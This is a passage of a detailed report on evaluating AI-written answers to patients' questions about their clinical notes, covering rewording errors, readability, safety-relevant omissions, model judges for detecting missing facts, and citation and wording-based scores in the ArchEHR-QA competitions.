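The comparison by Soni and Demner-Fushman is more relevant to patients' notes but less well controlled, because the copying method filled the word limit while the models chose their own length. Copying scored about the same as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 on average similarity to the clinicians' answers, and higher than both on shared medical concepts (35.0 against 31.3 and 32.8). It scored lower than all three models on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (30.4 against 36.9 to 38.7). Copied sentences apparently contain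 many of the right facts but don't connect them into an answer.

None of these researchers counted false statements in both a paraphrase and a summary of the same clinical note. The method Worledge and colleagues used would work for this. A model could write quoted, paraphrased and summarised versions from the same essential sentences, and clinicians could count the errors and losses in each.

### Typical errors of rewording

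*QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (AL-Smadi, 2026) includes two more cases from the dataset that help to show how meaning changes. One is about a 48-year-old man with heart failure who received milrinone, a drug that helps the heart pump. His ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, was 25%, which is very low. The other is about a woman whom doctors had tested for the cause of unusual headaches.

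The table combines errors from real answers with invented ones. The invented errors show what could easily go wrong with the same material.

| Error | What the doctors recorded | Reworded version | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged facts | Low oxygen led to an x-ray, which pointed to pneumonia | The x-ray showed low oxygen | Llama 4 |
| Merged facts | His heart failure was worsening, and his last scan showed an ejection fraction of 25% | The 25% reading confirmed that it was worsening | Clinician |
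| Changed cause | His heart stopped twice during surgery | Surgeons operated because his heart had stopped | Llama 4 |
| Lost negation | A check of his implanted defibrillator was "negative for any events" | The check found events | Invented |
| Widened negation | A scan ruled out a clot in the veins of her brain | Doctors ruled out blood clots | Clinician |
| Lost uncertainty | His cough came from heart failure or asthma | His cough came from heart failure | Invented |
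| Lost uncertainty | He "would benefit from milrinone" | He needed milrinone | Clinician |
| Altered number | Start dexamethasone at 6 mg every 6 hours | Start dexamethasone at 6 mg a day | Invented |
| Altered date | Surgeons repaired the aorta on 20 January and closed his chest on 22 January | Surgeons repaired the aorta and closed his chest on 20 January | Invented |

Merging facts is risky because the writer has to supply the connection between them. The clinician who wrote about the heart failure patient linked two true statements with "confirmed by". But the note also lists the 25% reading as part of the patient's medical background and gives no earlier reading for comparison, so the reading cannot show that his heart was getting worse.

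*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which presents a scale for rating summaries of clinical notes, includes a similar step in an example of useful synthesis. In the original facts, a patient had a high blood sugar reading (an HbA1c of 9.2%), was prescribed metformin and reported not following dietary advice. The summary attributes the patient's poor diabetes control to "suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes".

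A clinician might find that conclusion helpful in a summary, but in an answer to a patient it would be unfaithful under the notes-only rule, because it adds a cause that the facts do not establish. It could also lead a patient who takes metformin every day to think that the doctor had accused them of skipping it.

Errors can also occur without merging. Büns and colleagues used Google's Gemini to paraphrase material for training their system and found that the paraphrases occasionally changed the medical meaning. They don't report how often this happened, so the finding shows only that the problem exists.

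Clinicians made several of the errors in the table, in answers that a second expert was supposed to review. These errors are easy to miss because each reworded version sounds like the original. For example, shortening "a blood clot in the veins of your brain" to "blood clots" could wrongly reassure a woman with a swollen, painful leg.

The altered dose is probably the most dangerous example. Six milligrams every six hours is 24 mg a day, so the reworded version cuts the daily dose by three-quarters. A program that checked only whether "6 mg" appears in the note would pass the answer. To catch the error, it would have to compare the amount, the interval and the route together.

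AL-Smadi avoided this risk by telling the model, Qwen3-4B, not to reproduce medication lists or dosing schedules. This prevents the model from giving wrong doses, but also stops it from giving correct ones. A model that obeyed this instruction could not properly answer the woman who asked about the order of her husband's tablets, because she needed the dexamethasone schedule.

Quoting doses, dates and follow-up instructions would be safer, because they are short and a small change to them can do harm. The rest of the answer could be in the system's own words. A separate check could then look for words such as "because", "due to" and "confirmed by", and test whether the note supports the connection between the facts as well as the facts themselves. In the aneurysm case, that check should flag both Llama 4's last sentence and the quoted answer's opening.

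### Readability

A faithful answer can still be too hard for a patient to read. Arvan and colleagues compared answers from their GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 system with clinicians' answers to the same 20 development questions. The last column gives results from their slower version, which rewrites the style of an answer before shortening it.

| Average per answer | Clinicians | Submitted system | With separate rewriting |
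|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 73.5 | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| Words per sentence | 18.0 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 13.9 | 12.5 |

The grades come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses the length of sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The model's longer sentences explain only about 0.7 of the 3.2-grade difference, and its longer words explain the rest. The model also used more nouns and adjectives and fewer small connecting words, such as "the" and "of".

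Separate rewriting closed just over two-fifths of the gap. The extra delay may be acceptable for a portal message that a clinician will review later, but less so in a live chat. Arvan and colleagues did not have patients or clinicians judge the answers, so the study cannot show whether patients understood the rewritten ones better or whether the rewriting changed any facts.

The difficulty comes partly from the instructions, since the task does not require lay language. Majeedi and colleagues told their model to preserve exact clinical terms and write in a professional register, while Hosen and colleagues restricted theirs to precise medical terminology. Exact terms reduce the risk of a wrong substitution, but patients then have to translate them into plain language themselves.

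Hosen and colleagues describe their answers as accessible, citing a score of 59.2 on SARI, a measure designed for text simplification. But the system built by Arvan and colleagues scored 58.8 with answers that required nearly 14 years of schooling to read. SARI scores are higher for answers that resemble the reference answers, which clinicians wrote in professional language, so a high score is weak evidence that a patient could read the answer.

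Even the clinicians' answers are harder than US health agencies usually advise for patients, which is about a sixth- to eighth-grade level. A plain answer to the aneurysm question is possible within the limit:

> Surgeons operated because your father's main artery had burst. They repaired it with a fabric tube. To do this, they cooled his body and stopped his blood flow for a time. His heart also stopped twice during the operation.

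This has 39 words and a reading grade of about 5, compared with 57 words and about grade 16 for Llama 4's answer. It also distinguishes "deep hypothermic circulatory arrest", in which surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation on purpose, from a cardiac arrest, which is an emergency. A family reading Llama 4's answer without an explanation could take both for emergencies.

The formula measures only length, not whether an answer is clear or correct. "His heart stopped, so they operated" would get an excellent grade even though it repeats Llama 4's mistake. Plain words can also be vague. The heart failure patient's "wedge pressure", an estimate of pressure on the left side of the heart, "improved" from 30 to 22. If he were told only that his heart pressure had improved, he might think it had gone up.

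Sometimes a note already contains a plain sentence that the system can quote. The heart failure note includes the sentence "cardiac output and wedge pressure significantly improved", but its discharge instructions also describe "improvement in your heart's pump function". The clinician's answer combined the two and kept the jargon. When two sentences state the same fact, a system could choose the one that staff wrote for the patient. The aneurysm excerpt has no such sentence, so a system would have to reword it in plain language.

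## Details left out that bear on the patient's safety

An answer can reword every sentence correctly and still leave out an instruction that the patient has to follow. Most omissions are harmless. Leaving out the 34 mm width of the repair tube matters little to the family of the man with the ruptured aorta, but leaving out the follow-up with the liver specialists could matter much more to the family of the woman with cirrhosis.

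### How to grade an omission

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, wrote a rubric for grading errors in clinical notes, including missing facts. A grader asks three questions in order:

1. Would a competent clinician plausibly act differently because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a later risk, as a missing allergy does? If so, it is also critical.
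3. Does it noticeably weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.

Any other omitted detail is peripheral, and a grader torn between two grades picks the lower one. When the answer is for a patient, the grader should first ask what the patient would do, because a clinician may never read the answer.

Grading was much more consistent with written definitions. Without them, two leading models that graded the same 171 details agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With the rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66 on a larger set. An independent clinician who graded 12 findings blind matched the rubric's grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

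### Relevance labels do not measure risk

Because ArchEHR-QA labels sentences only by their relevance to the question, an answer can get a perfect citation score and still be dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a patient asks, "Why did they give me antibiotics?" Her discharge summary has six sentences.

| Sentence | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You came in with a fever, a cough and low oxygen | Essential |
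| 2 | A chest x-ray showed pneumonia | Essential |
| 3 | We gave you antibiotics through a drip, then as tablets, and your fever went down | Essential |
| 4 | On the day you left, your blood was clotting too slowly | Not relevant |
| 5 | Stop taking warfarin until your repeat blood test on 16 March | Not relevant |
| 6 | The final report on your kidney scan is not ready yet | Not relevant |

A system answers:

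> You had pneumonia. You came in with a fever, a cough and low oxygen, and a chest x-ray showed an infection in your lungs. Doctors gave you antibiotics through a drip and then as tablets, and your fever went down.

This answer cites sentences 1, 2 and 3, so its precision, recall and strict citation F1 are all 100%. It is also clear and faithful. But warfarin slows clotting, and a patient who keeps taking it when her blood already clots too slowly could bleed seriously.

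The answer has 40 words, which leaves plenty of room to add "According to your notes, stop warfarin until your blood test on 16 March." Adding those 13 words and citing sentence 5 would make the reply safer but lower its benchmark scores, with precision falling to 75% and F1 to 86%.

The system that writes the answer might never receive the instruction, because trimming the excerpt or selecting evidence by relevance could already have removed it.

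### Does the warning belong in the answer?

There are good reasons to leave out the warfarin instruction. The patient asked about antibiotics, and the instruction is already in her discharge papers. If every reply repeated every instruction, a patient who asked five questions would read the same warnings five times and probably start to skip them.

The instruction may also be out of date. If she asks her question in June, the blood test was months ago and her doctors have probably restarted the drug. Stopping it again because of the reply could then lead to a clot or a stroke. A system that has only the discharge summary cannot determine whether the drug was restarted.

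Patients often write because they did not understand what happened in hospital, so it is risky to assume that they took in the discharge papers. Some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, which would give a clinician answering this question a reason to think of warfarin. A patient who gets a confident reply from her hospital's portal may also assume that it covers everything important.

It is probably best to put the warning in the reply but keep it separate from the answer. It should appear, with its date, when the instruction requires the patient to act, may still apply and could prevent serious harm. By this test, leaving out the warfarin is a safety-relevant omission, even though the reply fully answers her question. The kidney scan is less clear. The hospital should send her the result, but if it forgets, she won't know to ask for it.

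### The kinds of detail at stake

The table gives an example of each main kind of safety detail. The dexamethasone, liver and cough examples come from ArchEHR-QA cases, the headache example is adapted from the rubric by Fox and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Kind of detail | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medication change | Reduce dexamethasone in steps | The patient stops it suddenly |
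| Allergy | Penicillin caused a rash and swelling in hospital | The patient accepts penicillin from another doctor |
| Warning sign | Come back if the headache becomes sudden and severe | The patient waits at home |
| Follow-up | See the liver specialists | The patient misses the appointment |
| Pending result | The report on a kidney scan is not ready | Nobody asks for it |
| Uncertain diagnosis | The cough came from heart failure or asthma | The patient assumes that doctors have ruled one out |

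A system can add a missing allergy or appointment in a separate sentence, but it needs to express uncertainty within the statement that is uncertain, which still looks complete without the word "possible".

Clinicians also turn uncertain statements into definite ones when they write notes. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found 107 instances of this. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a firm diagnosis.

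### How often model-written text leaves things out

The most detailed count with severity grades comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations with actors as patients. They tried 18 methods on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note and transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

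| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. They stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were far more common overall. Checking only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the major errors in these notes.

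Other clinician reviews also find more omissions than hallucinations, but the size of the difference varies. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations in 147 AI-written chart summaries. It also cites *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. That study found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, though a few could still be dangerous.

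Some studies use ratings instead of counts. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing who had written which. The AI-written summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Their median completeness rating was 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians' summaries. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI-written summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

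AI-written notes can be only slightly less complete than physicians' notes but have a larger gap in safety. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, AI-written notes scored 0.16 points lower than physicians' notes for completeness on a five-point scale, but 0.44 lower for patient safety. They were also less correct, which may explain part of the safety gap.

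There is less evidence on text written for patients. Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 discharge summaries in plain language in *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*. In *Transforming Discharge Summaries Into Patient Friendly Language Format Using GPT 4*, Kim, Feldman and colleagues concluded from this work that physicians would have to review the rewritten summaries at first and that completeness and safety needed to improve. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these findings are mainly of historical interest.

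*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* looks at discharge instructions, which are closer to what a patient needs from a portal. It counts missing information as an omission only if it was "necessary for safe and effective patient care", which is close to the definition needed here. But the researchers chose cases to illustrate errors and did not estimate how common they were, because they found it hard to label errors reliably. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, a review of 30 such studies found only one that analysed the risk to patients.

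None of these rates applies directly to a 75-word answer. A consultation note should record nearly everything of clinical importance, so each missing fact is a possible fault, but a short answer should leave out most of the note. About three-quarters of the sentences in an ArchEHR-QA excerpt are not essential, so leaving them out should not count as an error. The finding that serious omissions outnumber serious inventions is the most likely to carry over, because a tighter word limit gives a model less room to invent and forces it to leave out more.

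### Why a missing fact is hard to find

A person or a program can check a statement in an answer by looking for the note sentence that supports it. The constructed answer about pneumonia has three sentences, and all three pass this check. But the answer leaves out the warfarin, and nothing in it points to the omission. To notice the omission, a checker has to read the whole note, decide what the patient needs to know and compare that with the answer. The checker can misread the note or misjudge what the patient needs to know.

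Language models are worse at noticing missing information than at checking what is present. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models were given an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding inserted text, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average when they had to find deleted text. AbsenceBench suggests that this comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to one another, because a gap contains no text to relate.

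### What model judges miss

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested whether a model judge, a language model that grades another model's text, can find omissions in clinical notes. They work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and one of the judges they tested was their own. They released the test notes, prompts and judgements.

The notes came from acted or scripted consultations. The researchers considered using existing clinician-written notes as the standard, but all 98 they checked differed materially from the transcript. They instead had models list the facts in each transcript and correct the notes to match. To make each flawed note, they deleted, added or altered one fact in a corrected note. The main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 complete notes.

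The judge was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The researchers tested eight basic designs, varying whether it checked only faithfulness or completeness as well, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. To measure how well it could detect flaws at best, they compared its score for each flawed note with its score for the complete version. Guessing would rank the flawed note lower half the time. Counting ties as half, the designs ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when facts had been left out.

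In real use, the judge has no complete version to compare with, so it has to decide whether to flag a note from that note alone. The table shows how often several judge designs flagged notes with an omission and how often they wrongly flagged complete ones.

| Check | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only, one verdict | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, eight verdicts | 42.3% | 32.1% |
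| Faithfulness and completeness, eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Composo's judge, told that omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| The same judge without that line | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| The same judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Composo's prompt originally contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions nearly doubled detection compared with deletion alone, without increasing false alarms. Anyone who uses a model judge should therefore ask explicitly for omissions, but even with that instruction this judge missed three-quarters of them.

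Checking fact by fact worked better. The method in the second-last row of the table has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. GPT-5.5 removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest with the rubric.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
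4. GPT-5.5 looks again for the absent facts, and has to quote the note if it finds one.
5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. On a smaller set of notes, flagging those with a low average score caught 7.6% of omissions. Using the same verdicts to flag any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same false alarm rate of 2.1%.

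Fox and colleagues also gave the ordinary judge the finished list of facts but still asked for a single score. This produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest apparently came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact.

A program that repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps those that score better produced the prompt in the last row. This prompt also has the model list facts first, but it worked only after the researchers gave GPT-5.4 room to reason before answering. It caught 58.9% of critical omissions, against 39.7% for the five-step method. However, it flags an omission only by giving a low score, while the five-step method names the missing fact.

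Both methods nearly always failed when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, one method caught none and the other caught four. This should matter less in a 75-word answer, which has little room to repeat anything.

The weak results for the basic designs may understate what current judges can do, partly because stronger models have come out since. GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning in those tests, and allowing it some raised the share of omission pairs that one basic design ranked correctly from 57% to 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, caught 19.9% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms using a basic prompt that was almost useless with GPT-5.4. But in each of these comparisons, added and altered facts were still much easier to find than missing ones.

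The human checks were small. A physician who is also one of the study's authors reviewed ten notes on which the five-step method and the best basic judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the five-step method on all ten. The same physician also reviewed ten facts that the method had flagged as critical, and called only one critical at first and six after seeing more context, though all ten were clinically material.

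The main obstacle to checking answers to patients for omissions is deciding which facts each answer should include. A judge that checked 75-word answers against all 38 facts from a consultation would flag nearly every answer, so someone must first list only the facts that belong in the reply.

### Learning from clinicians what matters

OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues at Stanford published in 2026, takes that decision from past clinical practice. Clinicians have written hospital summaries for decades, and what they chose to include is evidence of what they thought important. The system works in four steps:

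1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence in the notes from past admissions with the summary that a clinician wrote. It labels the sentence's content as absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated.
2. A small language model learns from these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include.
3. For a new patient, this model ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
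4. A larger model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100. Sentences that it does not cover become candidate omissions.

The data contained 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic hospital. Each summary was the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay. On 750 admissions held out for testing, the small model ranked a sentence whose content appeared in the summary above one whose content did not 82.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini did so 80.6% of the time when asked directly how likely a physician was to include each sentence.

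The labels are imperfect. Two clinicians who labelled 300 sentences agreed with each other on 81% of them, and GPT-5-mini agreed with the clinicians on about 70%. The system never checked about half the sentences labelled as worth including, because they were not among the top 100.

Lin and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries for 25 admissions. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance, without knowing which system each omission came from.

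| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that at least one clinician confirmed | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| Candidates that both confirmed | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |
| Omissions per summary that at least one confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model used for the last step. Also using that model to judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

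The two clinicians agreed on only about half of the OmitEHR omissions that either one confirmed. They saw a short AI-written explanation with each candidate, which may have persuaded them to confirm it. The researchers included no decoys, so the results can't show how readily a reviewer would call a harmless gap an omission. No one read the full records to count the omissions that OmitEHR missed.

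The greater problem for patient safety is that OmitEHR learns what clinicians usually write, which is not always what a patient needs. If clinicians tend to leave pending results out of the hospital course, the model will learn to rank them low. Warning signs and instructions for home often appear in other parts of a discharge summary, so the model may also rank those low. The same method could learn from clinicians' replies to portal messages instead. Lin and colleagues suggest accounting for the reader's question as a next step.

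### A must-include list for each patient

A system could combine these ideas by making a list of safety items for each discharge summary and checking every reply against it.

1. **Extract.** A model reads the full discharge summary and lists every medication change, allergy, warning sign, appointment, pending result and uncertain diagnosis, with the sentence that records it. It does not see the patient's question or a draft answer, so neither can influence the list.
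2. **Grade.** A second model grades each item with a written rubric. It also records whether the patient has to do something and by what date.
3. **Write.** The system answers the question in 75 words, then puts any critical item that may still apply on a separate line, using the extra words reserved for warnings.
4. **Check.** A model marks each required item as present or absent in the finished reply. For a medicine, the drug, the action and the date must all match the note.
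5. **Correct.** If an item is absent, the system adds the note's own sentence or sends the reply to a clinician.

In the constructed example, the list would contain the warfarin instruction, the slow clotting and the kidney scan. The separate line could be:

> From your discharge summary of 12 March: stop warfarin until your blood test on 16 March. After the test, follow your clinic's instructions.

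This takes 23 words. The second sentence is not in the note, but it helps protect a patient who reads the message after the test.

No published study has tested the whole procedure on answers to patients, but there is evidence for several of the steps. Fox and colleagues' results support judging each item separately and having a rule that applies whenever a critical item is missing. Asgari and colleagues' experiments support naming the kinds of detail a model must include. Each row in the table covers 25 notes written by GPT-4.

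| Method | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with more detailed rules | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts, then write from the list | 47 | 188 |
| Fill in a form, first prompt | 61 | 130 |
| Fill in a form, last prompt | 0 | 54 |

The more detailed rules required the model to always record whether the patient had drug allergies, list each medicine with its dose and frequency, and include important negative findings. The last form-filling prompt had the same rules. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is impressive, but the researchers revised their prompts after seeing earlier results, apparently on the same consultations. Some major omissions would probably recur with new patients.

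In the experiment in the third row, extracting facts first roughly doubled the major omissions and raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The list of facts replaced the transcript, so the model that wrote the note could not recover anything the list had lost or distorted. Fox and colleagues instead used a list only to check a finished note. A system for patients should do the same, and let the model that writes the answer see the original notes.

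The procedure fails if the list is incomplete, because no later step checks for missing items. Extraction can be very good on clean material. On scripted consultations, Fox and colleagues recovered 646 of the 650 facts the scriptwriters had listed, though this excludes a few lists that failed a quality check. Recordings of acted consultations were harder, and 19 of the first 57 lists failed the check. Changes to the prompt, the input and the rules for removing doubtful items cut this to four. Discharge summaries are full of abbreviations and repeated text, so a hospital would have to measure how well extraction works on its own records.

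### What false alarms cost

Suppose a portal sends 1,000 replies and 100 of them omit something critical. The table shows the expected results if the two best methods from Fox and colleagues performed on these replies as they did on clinical notes. The real notes came from three commercial products that write notes from recorded consultations.

| Method and test notes | Real omissions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
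|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, constructed notes | 25 | 24 | 50% |
| One prompt, constructed notes | 37 | 56 | 40% |
| Five steps, real notes | 52 | 202 | 20% |
| One prompt, real notes | 85 | 398 | 18% |
| One prompt, real notes, stricter threshold | 32 | 47 | 41% |

On real notes, both methods caught more omissions but raised far more false alarms. Some of those alarms may have been right, because the earlier review that found no omissions in the notes counted as complete may have missed some. Still, a hospital could not assume that a threshold from a published test would work on its own replies.

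A clinician can dismiss a false alarm quickly if it points to one named item, such as a warfarin instruction, because they only need to check whether the reply includes it. If the alarm is only a low score, they have to reread the whole record. In either case, a reviewer who finds that four alarms in five are wrong may stop taking them seriously.

If the system corrects replies automatically, a false alarm adds an unnecessary sentence. Usually that only wastes the patient's time, but an outdated instruction to stop a drug could injure someone. A clinician should therefore review any medication change whose date has passed before it is added to a reply.

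The five-step method costs $0.45 for a single note, about ten times as much as the single prompt. Most of that is for making and grading the list, which a hospital would do only once per discharge summary. Each further reply about the same stay would need only the check, which costs about $0.04.

A must-include list for a 75-word answer should contain very few items, and only serious ones. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes that lacked any supporting fact, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. Good notes often leave out supporting facts, and good short answers leave out even more.

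## Citations, scores and what they miss

A citation lets a patient or clinician check a statement against the note. A program can also count citations, and they counted for half of each system's overall score in the 2025 competition. But an answer can have perfect citations and still misstate the note, and a score based on comparing wording can be higher for a dangerous answer than for a safe one.

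### Linking answer sentences to the note

In the 2026 evidence alignment subtask, a system receives the patient's question, the numbered note sentences and an answer split into numbered sentences. It returns pairs linking answer sentences to their sources in the note, such as answer sentence 2 with note sentence 5. An answer sentence can have several sources or none. Precision is the share of the system's pairs that are also in the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's pairs that the system found.

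The team BIT.UA-AAUBS had the best F1, 81.5%. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team prompted existing models without retraining them. MedGemma 3 27B, an open-weight medical model from Google, was highly competitive with the right prompt, while proprietary models depended less on the prompt's wording.

| System (147 test cases) | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
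|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonker and colleagues | Several tested | 88.0% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Irankhah and Fodeh | Vote across several models | 83.3% | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Arvan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 (2025) | 83.6% | 76.3% | 79.8% |
| Majeedi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 84.3% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| Hosen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.8% | 71.1% | 76.9% |

Seven of the eight leading teams that Majeedi and colleagues list had higher precision than recall. About seven in eight of the winning system's links lead to a sentence in the answer key, but the system misses about a quarter of the links it should give. Some of the missing links matter little because the statement has another source.

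Other omissions leave someone checking the answer without the reason for a treatment. For the man with heart failure, Hosen and colleagues found that their system linked the procedures and their outcomes correctly. It missed three sentences that gave the background to his admission and the evidence for the diagnosis, including his ejection fraction of 25%.

The subtask is easier than linking in a working portal because clinicians wrote the answers. A portal would have to link answers written by a model, which may include invented statements that should get no link. The subtask can't support Hosen and colleagues' conclusion that strict linking reduced hallucinations, because their system linked the clinicians' answers and could not change them.

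### Five votes on each link

Arvan and colleagues, the UIC team, used a simple voting method:

1. GPT-5.2 reads the questions, the note and the answer, and lists the pairs. The prompt tells it to cite only the note sentence that directly states the fact.
2. The system repeats this until it has five independent lists.
3. A program counts how many lists contain each pair and keeps those with at least three votes.

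The number of votes is a rough guide to whether a link is right. On the development cases, about 80% to 90% of links with five votes were correct, compared with 55% to 70% of those with three and 15% to 20% of those with one. Lowering the threshold from four votes to three raised recall from 72.1% to 76.3% and lowered precision from 86.0% to 83.6%. A hospital could use the counts to decide which links a clinician should check. But even a link with five votes can be wrong, because five runs of one model can repeat the same mistake.

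The prompt also warns about four common errors. A model may cite background sentences along with the one that states the fact, or leave out a source it has already used for another claim. It may cite a sentence for a conclusion that no single sentence states, or cite a heading, as the evasive answer about antibiotics did.

Majeedi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its links twice before voting. In one test, the model checks whether the answer sentence would lose specific evidence if the note sentence were removed. This works well for a fact that appears once. But in the aneurysm case, sentences 1 and 2 both record the rupture, so the evidence remains if either is removed, and a model that applied the test literally could reject both. The extra checks did not produce a higher F1 than UIC's five votes, though UIC also used a newer model.

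Irankhah and Fodeh gave their models both the whole answer and its separate sentences, so the models could tell what a word like "it" referred to. After the vote, the system also linked any pair of sentences whose vectors were similar enough. The best configuration with this step reached an F1 of 88.8% on the development cases and 80.4% on the test cases. A configuration that relied on repeated sampling reached 83.4% on the development cases. Adding links by similarity is risky for instructions, because "stop warfarin" and "restart warfarin" are similar sentences with opposite meanings.

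### What a citation proves

A correct citation proves that the note contains a sentence relevant to the statement, but the statement may not match that sentence. In the sample answer to the aneurysm question on the ArchEHR-QA page for 2025, the statement that the man's aneurysm "was caused by the rupture" of an aneurysm cites sentence 1. That is the right sentence to cite, but it records that the aneurysm ruptured, so the answer reverses cause and effect.

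The sample answer cites sentences 1, 2 and 8. Only sentences 1 and 2 are essential, and strict citation F1 counts only essential sentences as correct. Lenient citation F1 also counts supplementary sentences as correct, which in this case means sentence 3.

| Score | Sentences that count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 and 2 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 80% |
| Lenient | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 67% |

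Despite its name, the lenient score is lower here, because the answer loses marks for not citing sentence 3. The 2025 baseline also scored lower on the lenient version (35.9%) than on the strict one (43.7%). The scoring seems to have changed in 2026, when every system in the selection results had the same recall under both versions. Systems apparently no longer lost marks for leaving out a supplementary sentence, so lenient scores from the two years are not comparable.

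Neither version detects the reversed cause. Llama 4's answer to the same question wrongly gives the cardiac arrests during surgery as a reason for the surgery, yet it scores even higher. It cites sentences 1, 2 and 3, for a strict F1 of 80% and a lenient F1 of 100%.

An invented statement can also go unpenalized if it has no citation. According to the 2025 rules, the scoring may ignore unsupported sentences. If a system added "She can stop her other medicines now" to a well-cited answer without a source, the answer's citation F1 would stay the same. A safer portal would clearly mark uncited statements or send them to a clinician.

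### Scores that compare wording

The competitions also compare each answer with a reference text. In 2025 they used six measures.

| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | How many of the answer's short word sequences also appear in the reference |
| ROUGE | How much of the wording the two texts share; the version used here looks for words in the same order |
| SARI | How well the answer adds, keeps and deletes words, compared with the source text and the reference |
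| BERTScore | How closely the words match in meaning, according to vectors from a language model |
| AlignScore | How well one text supports the information in the other, according to a trained model |
| MEDCON | How far the medical concepts in the two texts overlap |

BLEU, ROUGE and SARI count shared words, while BERTScore, AlignScore and MEDCON are meant to compare meaning. The relevance score is the average of all six after conversion to a common scale. In 2025, the overall score was the average of the relevance score and strict citation F1. In 2026, the answer-writing subtask used only the six measures, so citations did not affect its scores.

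A small example shows the danger of counting words. Suppose the reference is "Stop taking warfarin until your blood test." ROUGE-L, the basic form of the version used here, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

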